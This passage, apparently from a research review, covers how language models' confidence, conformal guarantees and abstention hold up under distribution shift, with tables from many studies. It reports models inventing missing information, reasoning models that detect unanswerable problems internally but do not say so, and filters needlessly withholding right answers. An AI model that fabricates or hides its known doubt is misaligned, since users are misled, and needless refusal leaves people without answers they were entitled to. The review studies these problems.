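The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The loss of coverage is at most the average change, measured by this distance, that such a swap makes to the distribution of the scores. If the cases are exchangeable, a swap does not change that distribution, so no coverage is lost.

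For a large shift, the bound is too loose to be useful. The pharmacy's mix of questions is at a distance of 0.5 from the original mix. If the cases are independent, each swap distance is then at most 2 × 0.5 − 0.5² = 0.75. With 99 calibration cases, the bound allows a loss of 74 points and guarantees coverage of only 16%, although the actual loss was 25 points. To guarantee 85%, the share of dosing questions could rise by only about 2.5 points. The bound helps to explain why conformal prediction loses little coverage under small shifts, but a company can't calculate it without knowing how much its new questions differ from the old ones.

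### The same questions with different settings

Coverage can also fall when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight models of up to about 7 billion parameters and changed only how the models ran. They used 12 combinations of temperature, which makes the token probabilities sharper or flatter, and numerical precision, which companies often reduce to save memory.

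The table shows coverage when the models ran at 4-bit precision with a low temperature of 0.5. The target was 90%. The last column takes each model's coverage with the least suitable calibration settings and averages it over the eight models.

| Question set | Calibrated with the same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
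| CommonsenseQA | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| DBPedia-14 | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |
| MobileActions | 0.901 | 0.897 | 0.882 |

MMLU-Pro is the hardest case. The lowest coverage for any single model there was 0.443, and even the sets that met the target were not very informative, because they contained 6.2 to 7.8 answers on average for questions with at most ten options.

Doula and Mühlhäuser don't offer a theory that predicts the size of the loss, but the effect of temperature on scores probably explains much of it. Suppose a question has two options, and the model's raw score for the right one is 2 below its raw score for the wrong one. At a temperature of 2, the right answer gets a probability of 1/(1 + e) ≈ 0.27 and a conformal score of 0.73. At a temperature of 0.5, its probability is 1/(1 + e⁴) ≈ 0.02 and its conformal score is 0.98. A threshold of 0.9 fitted at a temperature of 2 would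 include the right answer at that temperature but exclude it at 0.5, even though the model prefers the same option at both.

Mismatched settings can also raise coverage. On DBPedia-14, a text classification task, Qwen2.5 7B had a coverage of 0.908 when the settings matched and an average of 0.946 when they didn't. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and precision can each cause the problem alone, but their averages seem to include calibration settings that differ in both, so they don't fully separate the two.

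A company that knows which settings it might use can calibrate with each one and keep the largest threshold. On MMLU-Pro, this restored coverage to between 0.90 and 0.97. But the prediction sets can become much larger. For Gemma 2 2B on DBPedia-14, they grew from 3.5 to 6.0 of the 14 categories.

### A threshold can be safe and useless

Conformal risk control applies the same idea to a model that may decline to answer. It limits the error rate among the questions the model answers, rather than returning a set of answers. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) used an error budget of 10%. From 100 candidate thresholds, they chose the most permissive one for which the calibration data gave 95% confidence that the error rate was within budget.

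They then applied thresholds fitted on MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge, whose school science questions are much easier. Llama 3.1 8B answered 28.8% of the ARC questions, compared with 69.5% when they calibrated on ARC itself. Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B stayed within their error budget only because they answered no questions, which made the transfer useless for them. Similarly, recalibration maps fitted on hard questions made models underconfident on easy ones.

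Other shifts made the threshold unsafe. When Salem and colleagues changed the prompt to ask Qwen for step-by-step reasoning, the old threshold let it answer 67.4% of the questions with an error rate of 20.3%, twice the allowed rate. Recalibrating with the new prompt reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36.0% of the questions. A more formal prompt had little effect.

The guarantee also failed when the calibration data contained equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions but half of the test questions were hard. The error rate exceeded the 10% budget in 47% of trials for Qwen and 32% for Llama. The shift doesn't explain all of these failures, because even without it the three models exceeded the budget in 9–11% of trials, although the method should allow only 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this excess to the small calibration sets of about 586 questions.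 Choosing the most permissive of 100 thresholds may also have contributed, since each candidate is another chance for a bad threshold to pass by luck.

### What each repair has to know

Weighted conformal prediction reweights the calibration cases to resemble the target, as a company can do for recalibration. Barber and colleagues describe a 2019 version by Tibshirani and colleagues for covariate shift. At the pharmacy, each dosing question gets a weight of 3.5. By weight, 0.2 × 0.5 × 3.5 = 35% of the calibration cases lie beyond the old threshold, so the method raises the threshold until only 10% do. As with recalibration, the weights must be accurate, and they can't correct for a concept shift. Reweighting the MMLU-Pro questions raised Llama's answer rate on ARC from 28.8% to 37.8%, far below 69.5%.

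Barber and colleagues propose weighting past cases by amounts fixed in advance, for example by making each case count 1% less than the one after it. This needs only a rough idea of which cases are most relevant. On Australian electricity data that drifted over two and a half years, such weights raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%, against a target of 90%. After a sudden change, the method needs time to recover. With these weights, the bound on lost coverage is 37 points 100 cases after the change, and 5 points after 300 cases. If the new cases are nothing like the old ones, no weighting can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

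Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024) choose the weights automatically for text generation in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*. Before each word, their method finds calibration examples with similar activations and gives the closest ones the most weight. They calibrated two small language models on Wikipedia and tested them on other web text, where coverage was between 0.935 and 0.969. These weights depend on the data, which the original proof doesn't allow, and Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that the possible loss of coverage is hard to estimate. The prediction sets were also large, containing 15% to 59% of the vocabulary.

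Adaptive online methods need no description of the shift, but they have to learn the right answers soon after making their predictions. Barber and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Gibbs and Candès that makes the sets larger when recent coverage is too low and smaller when it is too high. A simple rule of this kind is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - m_t),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the error rate used to set the threshold for case $t$, $m_t$ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ controls the speed of adjustment. With a 90% target and $\gamma = 0.01$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009 and each success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when there are nine successes for every miss. This could work for daily price forecasts, but not for a clinic that learns the correct diagnosis months later, if at all. Coverage is also an average over time, so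 dosing questions could still do worse than trivia.

Group-conditional methods set a separate threshold for each kind of question. If dosing questions have their own threshold, their coverage is 90% whatever share of the questions they make up. Users of these methods have to know which groups matter and have labelled examples from each. With a 90% target, a group with fewer than nine examples has no finite threshold, so its prediction sets must include every possible answer. The new questions must also be exchangeable with the calibration questions within each group, which fails if the pharmacy asks about rarer drugs than those in the calibration set.

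In the test with more hard questions, separate thresholds for the three difficulty levels kept Qwen and Llama within the error budget in every trial. For Gemma, the share of trials over budget fell only from 15% to 11%. Salem and colleagues had defined difficulty by each model's own confidence, which could have exaggerated the benefit. But when they used another model's confidence, a single threshold still exceeded the error budget in 31–39% of trials, compared with 2–7% for separate thresholds.

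Protecting every group at once leaves more questions unanswered. Without any shift, a stricter version that checks all the groups together reduced the share of ARC questions answered from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen and from 29.4% to 8.4% for Gemma.

If labels from the target are available, calibrating on them directly may be simplest. The table shows the share of ARC questions that Llama answered for each number of labelled ARC questions Salem and colleagues used.

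| Labelled ARC questions | ARC labels only (%) | ARC and MMLU-Pro labels together (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28.8 |
| 25 | 0 | 32.7 |
| 50 | 27.7 | 33.7 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 35.8 |
| 250 | 68.2 | 38.6 |
| 500 | 70.4 | 41.7 |

With 25 labels, no threshold can pass the test, even if every answer is right. If the true error rate were 10%, the model would still have a 0.9²⁵ ≈ 7% chance of making no mistakes, which is more than the 5% that the test allows. With no mistakes, it takes 29 answers to pass. The old labels helped when there were few new ones, but from 100 ARC labels onwards they made the threshold needlessly strict. Even 500 new labels didn't help on TriviaQA, whose questions have no answer options. The models answered nothing, presumably because no threshold could keep their errors within the limit.

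## Can models abstain when questions leave familiar ground?

In selective answering, a model answers a question if its confidence reaches a chosen threshold and otherwise abstains, for instance by replying "I don't know". Many models decline most questions about news from after their training cutoff. Abstaining is harder when an unfamiliar question looks ordinary, because the model has to detect that its answer is unreliable.

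Thresholds set on familiar questions often let through too many wrong answers on unfamiliar ones. Training a model to abstain can make it more cautious on unfamiliar questions too, but it then withholds many right answers.

### Choosing a threshold

Let $\hat{P}$ be the model's confidence, $\tau$ the threshold, and $C$ 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On a distribution $D$ of questions,

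$$\text{answer rate} = P_D(\hat{P} \ge \tau), \qquad \text{error rate} = P_D(C = 0 \mid \hat{P} \ge \tau).$$

Lowering the confidence threshold raises the answer rate and usually the error rate too. A risk-coverage curve plots these two rates against each other for every threshold. "Coverage" here means the answer rate, not the coverage of conformal sets. Like AUROC, the curve depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so a company with labelled answers from the distribution where it will use the model can choose a suitable threshold from the curve even if the model is badly calibrated. For the same threshold to work on other questions, a given confidence level must also correspond to about the same accuracy on them.

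Suppose a company wants at most 10% of a model's answers to be wrong. It tests the model on 100 source questions and then uses it on 100 target questions. The table shows the number of answers at each confidence level.

| Confidence | Source: answers | Source: right | Target: answers | Target: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 38 | 30 | 27 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 17 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.60 | 40 | 24 | 30 | 6 |

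On the source, a threshold of 0.8 lets the model answer 60 questions with 5 mistakes, an error rate of 8%. On the target, it answers 70 questions with 23 mistakes, or 33%. The ranking is slightly better on the target (AUROC 0.80 against 0.75), and a threshold of 0.9 would keep the error rate there at 10%. But the company needs correct answers to some of the target questions to find that threshold.

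### A predictor of errors

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) appears to be the first study of this problem in language processing. Kamath and colleagues trained BERT on SQuAD, where a model answers questions by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. They then tested it on equal mixtures of SQuAD and one of five other datasets, with passages from sources such as news articles and web snippets. The model got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, 40% to 48% on four of the other datasets, and 18% on the fifth.

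When the model gave its answer a probability of 0.6, the answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time elsewhere. Because of this difference, confidence ranks answers less reliably by their chance of being right when the two kinds of question are mixed. In the example above, target answers with a confidence of 0.85 are right half the time, while source answers with a confidence of 0.60 are right 60% of the time. Any single threshold that accepts these source answers also accepts the less accurate target answers.

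Kamath and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to predict the first model's errors. They used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its only inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the first model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on data from SQuAD and an unfamiliar dataset different from the one used in the test. The table shows the share of questions the system could answer at two levels of accuracy, averaged over all 20 pairs of datasets.

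| Source of confidence | Answered at 80% accuracy (%) | Answered at 90% accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Same, with the model also trained on the second dataset | 51.8 | 22.8 |
| Predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Predictor trained on SQuAD and the second dataset | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9 | 66.6 |

At 80% accuracy, the predictor trained on SQuAD alone accounted for 5.4 of the 7.8 points gained, and adding unfamiliar data accounted for the other 2.4. The unfamiliar data probably helped because SQuAD yields few wrong answers with fairly high probability, while almost any other dataset yields many. The predictor can also learn which features accompany such errors. One is passage length, since longer passages contain more possible answers, and removing it lowered the answer rate from 56.1% to 51.7%. Similar datasets, such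 as two that use web snippets, helped each other most. No dataset helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

The predictor had almost no advantage when the test questions were all of one kind, so its main benefit was to score both kinds in the mixture on a common scale. Kamath and colleagues also took the answer rates from the curve for the test questions themselves, so their results show better ranking, but not that a threshold set in advance would have kept accuracy at 80%.

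### Thresholds set in advance

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, set their thresholds in advance. Qwen3 14B answered questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and they used one of two filters to select which answers to show. The first used the model's P(True), and the second was a copy of the model trained on 8,000 labelled TriviaQA answers to judge whether an answer is right. They calibrated both filters on TriviaQA and used them unchanged on NQ-Open. If the calibration had held, at most 35% of the answers shown would have been wrong at a threshold of 0.65, and at most 15% at 0.85.

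| Filter and threshold | TriviaQA: answered (%) | TriviaQA: wrong (%) | NQ-Open: answered (%) | NQ-Open: wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), 0.65 | 40.2 | 23.0 | 21.2 | 63.2 |
| Trained judge, 0.65 | 40.9 | 16.2 | 14.7 | 45.7 |
| Trained judge, 0.85 | 20.9 | 11.3 | 4.3 | 33.8 |

At 0.85, the P(True) filter showed two of 2,000 TriviaQA answers and one of 500 NQ-Open answers. Both filters stayed within the limits on TriviaQA but exceeded them on NQ-Open. The trained judge ranked NQ-Open answers much better than P(True) did (AUROC 0.787 against 0.648), which reduced the errors but didn't restore the level of confidence. Strict grading exaggerates the failure somewhat. A review of 75 NQ-Open responses, selected to cover different cases, found 19 correct answers that the automatic grading had marked wrong.

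Thresholds can carry over between similar tasks. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds fitted on one benchmark of long factual answers kept the error rate fairly close to its target on another, though less closely than on the original.

### Questions that nobody can answer

A model should also abstain when a question can't be answered, for example because it leaves out essential information. Kamath and colleagues found that this is a different task from abstaining in unfamiliar domains. Their predictor scored only 54.0% on a version of SQuAD with unanswerable questions, against 48.9% for always making the more common choice. These questions look just like answerable ones, so signs of an unfamiliar domain don't help.

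*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on opinion or ask about recent events. Others leave out a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram. The main measure was recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained or at least pointed out the problem.

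Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on a set of medical cases with missing information. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 to 405 billion parameters had almost no effect. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, which reasoning training usually targets. In those subjects, the models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

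The models expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but fail to report it. A larger reasoning budget made one of the reasoning models more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model, with little loss of precision (the share of abstentions that were appropriate).

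The evidence against reasoning training comes mainly from two fairly small models. A language model judged which responses counted as abstentions, and it was 88% accurate on a checked sample. Newer models may do better, although GPT-5.5 missed many of the unanswerable medical questions in *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional*.

### Does grading teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests reward models for guessing when they are unsure. These tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even an answer with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, so abstaining is never the best choice. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave at most partial credit. A model that abstains when unsure will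 therefore score below an otherwise identical model that always guesses, and developers who optimize for these benchmarks will tend to produce models that guess.

Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, an answer has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $p > t$. With a target of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so an answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. By comparing error rates across different targets, a tester can check whether a model follows the rule without asking it for a confidence.

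Kalai and colleagues' mathematics is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from benchmarks, and they report no experiment in which new grading changed a model's behavior. The best support in this direction is Kang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, where a small model stopped guessing once "I don't know" scored better than a blind guess.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics. Models are told in the prompt that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This one-point penalty corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5, meaning that a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, and only three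 of 36 models scored higher than that when the benchmark launched in November 2025.

The best score rose from 4.8 at launch to 33 in April 2026 and 44 in September. In October, the company behind the benchmark released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. The table shows how some models got their scores. Several figures are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores and rates.

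| Model | Version | Score | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Wrong, as a share of all questions not answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | −10 | 39 | 49 | 81 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 5 | 36 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 20 | 57 | 37 | 86 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 43 | 67 | 24 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 46 | 68 | 22 | 69 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 54 | 59 | 5 | 11 |

Claude Fable 5.1 scored far higher than Claude 4.1 Opus because it answered more questions correctly. When it didn't answer correctly, it was more likely than the older model to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining, although the questions it missed were probably harder. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.1 but ranked first because it abstained more. A model can evidently answer a wide range of questions correctly and still abstain instead of guessing, at least when it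 is prompted to.

A high score on the benchmark can't show that a model's restraint carries over to new kinds of question, because the benchmark doesn't compare a source domain with a target domain. Developers may also have trained for this style of test. Access to the published questions doesn't seem to have raised scores much, since scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

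### Would better incentives carry over to unfamiliar questions?

A penalty for wrong answers makes it worthwhile to abstain when the chance of being right is low, but the model still has to estimate that chance. Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as a separate cause of errors.

Terven and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3 14B on TriviaQA with penalties for wrong answers. In the version with the best average score, the share of TriviaQA questions answered fell from 79.4% to 27.6%, and the share of those answers that were wrong fell from 42.9% to 22.1%. On NQ-Open, which the model was not trained on, the answer rate fell from 57.1% to 10.0% and the error rate from 74.1% to 48.5%. The caution carried over to NQ-Open, but the model still scored below one that always abstains.

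Even on familiar questions, a model trained with a sensible reward may not learn to abstain when it should. The training method compares several responses to the same question and reinforces those with above-average rewards. If the model abstains in none of them, a larger penalty under Terven and colleagues' scoring rule lowers every reward by the same amount. Each response's reward relative to the average stays the same, so the model learns nothing from the larger penalty.

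Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found a related problem. They gave 1 point for success, $c$ points for a safe alternative and 0 for an error. In a maze with an easy safe exit, a reward of 0.1 for the exit made the model almost never use it, while every reward they tried from 0.3 upwards made it give up on the maze entirely. Once a model nearly always makes the same choice, it rarely tries another, and the updates that could change its behaviour shrink towards zero. Arora and colleagues avoided this by maximizing

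$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success and error on a task. The first term falls without limit as $p_S$ approaches zero, so the model always has a strong reason to attempt some solutions.

On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems and correct answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The model therefore left at least 73% of the problems unanswered, and at least a third of the answers it gave were still wrong.

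Other studies disagree about whether trained abstention carries over to new subjects. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports that abstention trained with reinforcement learning extends beyond the training domains. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained small models on questions about time. It found that supervised examples improved abstention somewhat on other subjects, while reinforcement learning made the models overconfident on them. A general willingness to abstain seems to transfer more easily than the ability to tell which answers are wrong.

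### The cost of needless refusal

In the example with 100 target questions, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 prevents 20 wrong answers and withholds 20 right ones. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, both thresholds score 24 points (47 − 23 and 27 − 3). If there is no penalty for wrong answers, the lower threshold scores 20 points more. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the higher threshold scores 0 and the lower one −160. Whether a refusal is needless therefore depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which differs between a trivia game and a pharmacy.

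A filter can withhold many right answers. In Terven and colleagues' results, averaged over the two thresholds, the trained judge showed right answers to 26% of questions from TriviaQA, the familiar dataset, although the model had right answers to at least 46%. On NQ-Open, the unfamiliar dataset, the judge showed right answers to 5% of questions, although the model had right answers to at least 15%. The judge therefore withheld at least 42% of the right answers on TriviaQA and at least 64% on NQ-Open, where the answers it did show were also less reliable.

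A low rate of wrong answers can hide how many correct answers a model withholds. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' ranking, giving wrong answers to 1% of the questions it failed to get right. It is a very small model that can hardly have known most of the answers. On version 1.1, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its overall score was below the top three, which implies that it got fewer than half of the questions right. The published rates don't show whether it didn't know the other answers or withheld some that it knew.

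More varied training data may reduce needless abstention. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained a probe to abstain when a question lacks the necessary information. After training on one dataset, the probe abstained on 26.9% of the answerable questions in HellaSwag, a dataset not used in training. When the same number of training examples came from two datasets, it abstained on 9.9%.

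## Can unfamiliar inputs be detected directly?

A confidence threshold can't filter out wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence. Another approach is to check whether the question differs from the data on which the model works well, and to treat the answer with caution if it does.

Detectors of this kind work well for models fine-tuned on one narrow task, where it is clear which data are familiar. There is less evidence that they work for general language models. Some of the best results for general models come from counting how often names appear in the training data.

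### Unfamiliar questions and wrong answers

A detector estimates whether a question resembles known data, while confidence should estimate whether the answer is right. A model can be right or wrong on both familiar and unfamiliar questions.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question | The capital of France | A popular misconception that the model repeats |
| Unfamiliar question | The sum of two long numbers that never appeared together in the training data | The city that a regional politician visited in 2023 |

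A system that relies only on a detector of unfamiliar inputs can withhold a correct answer to an unfamiliar sum and let through a misconception about a familiar topic. A model can also get a familiar question wrong because of how it is worded. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) describes "prompt-sensitive" knowledge, which a model gives in reply to some phrasings of a question but not others.

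### Highest class probability

The simplest score for a classifier is the probability of its top class,

$$s(x) = \max_k p(y = k \mid x).$$

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used the maximum softmax probability to detect both errors and unfamiliar inputs. This score tended to be higher for correctly classified examples than for misclassified or unfamiliar ones. The only reference data it needs is some familiar examples to set a threshold.

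Detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors are different tasks, and using one score for both confuses them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained on cats and dogs may be very confident that an airplane is one of the two. They also tested a language model trained on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. A score threshold that accepted 95% of MNLI examples also accepted more than 95% of examples from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, so the score was almost useless for telling the datasets apart. Accepting the SNLI examples need not be harmful, because SNLI has the same task as MNLI and the model may get many of them right.

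### Distance from familiar examples

A network represents each input as a list of numbers $z$. Let $\mu$ be the average of these lists over a set of familiar examples, and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. The (squared) Mahalanobis distance is

$$\mathrm{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu).$$

Suppose $z$ has two independent numbers with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input that differs from the average by 2 in only the first number has a distance of 2²/4 = 1. If it differs by 2 in only the second, the distance is 2²/0.25 = 16, because familiar examples vary little in that number.

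The main early test on text generation is *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022). The researchers fine-tuned one model to summarize BBC news and trained another to translate English into French. They also used a relative distance,

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = \mathrm{MD}(z) - \mathrm{MD}_0(z),$$

where $\mathrm{MD}_0$ is the distance from a broad sample of web text. It is positive when an input is closer to general web text than to the model's own training data. The method therefore needs two reference sets, but no labels for which outputs are good.

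The table shows how well three scores separated unfamiliar text from familiar text, measured by AUROC. Perplexity is high when the model assigns low probability to its output. The distances were calculated from the generated summaries for summarization and from the source sentences for translation.

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
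| Summaries: chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Translation: medical | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.840 |
| Translation: IT | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 |
| Translation: law | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 |

Perplexity was often worse than chance at detecting unfamiliar inputs, meaning that the models tended to give their outputs higher probability on unfamiliar text than on familiar text. A common failure was to summarize a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that could easily have a high probability.

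None of the scores detected the legal texts, but this did little harm because the model translated them well. The legal texts shared more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other translation set did.

Distance-based detection fails when the network has not learned the features that make an input different. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The AUROC for detecting the dogs was only 0.537, because the classifier represented dogs much like cats. On larger classifiers, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the features that helped detect one kind of unfamiliar image made it harder to detect others, so nobody could have chosen them in advance.

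*Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier distance scores performed notably poorly on text generation with language models. Its own method measures distances at every layer and trains a predictor on them. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) measures one distance from the features of right answers and another from those of wrong answers, then combines both with the model's confidence. Both methods learn from labelled answers, so they are closer to probes than to detectors of unfamiliarity.

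### The likelihood of the text

A language model can assign a probability to any text, including the question it is asked. A low probability might suggest that the question is unfamiliar. The only reference data this method needs is some familiar text to set a threshold.

The most probable text is not always typical. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads. A detector that flags only improbable sequences would accept 100 heads as normal. For the same reason, it could accept a text that repeats one common phrase.

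A better model of familiar data can even be a worse detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar data follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and unfamiliar data follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring inputs by their likelihood under the true familiar distribution gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below zero, gives 0.92, because it simply treats larger values as less likely. The useful quantity is the ratio

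$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})},$$

which requires some idea of what unfamiliar inputs look like. Relative distance supplies this with a sample of web text.

### Internal signs of a known name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of familiarity inside Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They asked it for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features, and scored each feature by

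$$s = f_{\text{unknown}} - f_{\text{known}},$$

where each $f$ is the share of names on which the feature is active. Some features worked for all four kinds of name. The best one was active on "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", but not on the real names. Such features were also more active on 283 songs released after the training cutoff.

These features affect what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the 2-billion-parameter chat model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the known-name feature made it invent facts about a fictional player it had declined to discuss before. Yet when asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

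A model can recognize a name without knowing a particular fact about the person or thing named. Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for signs of error and found a different feature that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. Both searches require access to the model's activations and a set of questions with known answers.

### How often names and phrases appear in training data

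A more direct way to measure familiarity is to search the training data, if the developer has published it. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) counted how often short phrases from questions and answers appeared in the 1.3 trillion tokens used to train RedPajama, an open model. On open questions, the counts for the question predicted correctness only weakly (AUROC about 0.6) and less well than token probability did, and very common answers were often wrong.

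Adding the counts to classifiers trained to separate right answers from wrong ones raised the best accuracy from 77.6% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 71.2% to 72.8% on CoQA, where the answers are in a given passage. On NQ-Open, the best accuracy rose from 64.2% to 73.3%, but results varied a lot between repeated runs. The classifiers with counts also used the probability of the question, so the counts may not explain all of the improvement.

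Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, used counts of how often names appear in training data to decide when a model should search Wikipedia. Their system searches before answering if the names in the question appear fewer than 1,000 times on average in OLMo-2's 4-trillion-token training data. As the model writes, the system also checks whether the names the model links in a sentence ever appear near each other in that data. If they don't, the system searches and has the model rewrite the sentence. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining several facts.

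| When the system searches | Exact answers (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 20.1 | 0 |
| Once for every question | 23.7 | 1.00 |
| Only if the names are rare | 27.6 | 0.76 |
| Only if linked names never appear together | 30.2 | 1.82 |
| In either case | 32.7 | 2.61 |

Searching only when names were rare beat searching every time. Both methods used the question as the search query, so rarity seems to be a useful sign of when to search. The check on linked names improved results further, but it also used more targeted queries, which may explain part of the gain.

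With the same counts, GPT-5-chat, whose training data are secret, reached 59.7%, compared with 51.0% with the best competing method. OLMo-2's data apparently overlap enough with those of other models to be a useful substitute. These figures don't measure calibration, but a rare name could also be a reason to lower the model's confidence.

### Does combining the signals help?

Ren and colleagues combined perplexity and relative distance by adding their percentile ranks. An output at the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance scores 110, so the system withholds it before an output at the 60th and 30th, which scores 90. The table shows how well each score ranked outputs by quality, measured by Kendall's rank correlation (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match). People rated the summaries, and an automatic measure rated the translations.

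| Score | Summaries: familiar | Summaries: all | Translations: familiar | Translations: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative distance | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Both | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.321 | 0.361 |

The combination was clearly better on the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar text, but made almost no difference on familiar text alone. Distance was a weak predictor of which BBC summaries were good. It probably helped on the mixture by separating datasets on which the model did well from those on which it did badly. The error predictor of Kamath and colleagues also helped mainly on mixtures.

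Li and colleagues found that, for images, combining the highest class probability with distance gave no consistent benefit over distance alone. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues were trying to detect unfamiliar images, not to predict the quality of an output.

### Three ways to use a warning

A system can use a warning to lower the model's confidence. If $u$ is the probability that a question is unfamiliar, and $a_F$ and $a_U$ are the model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions at its stated confidence, the corrected confidence is

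$$(1-u)\,a_F + u\,a_U.$$

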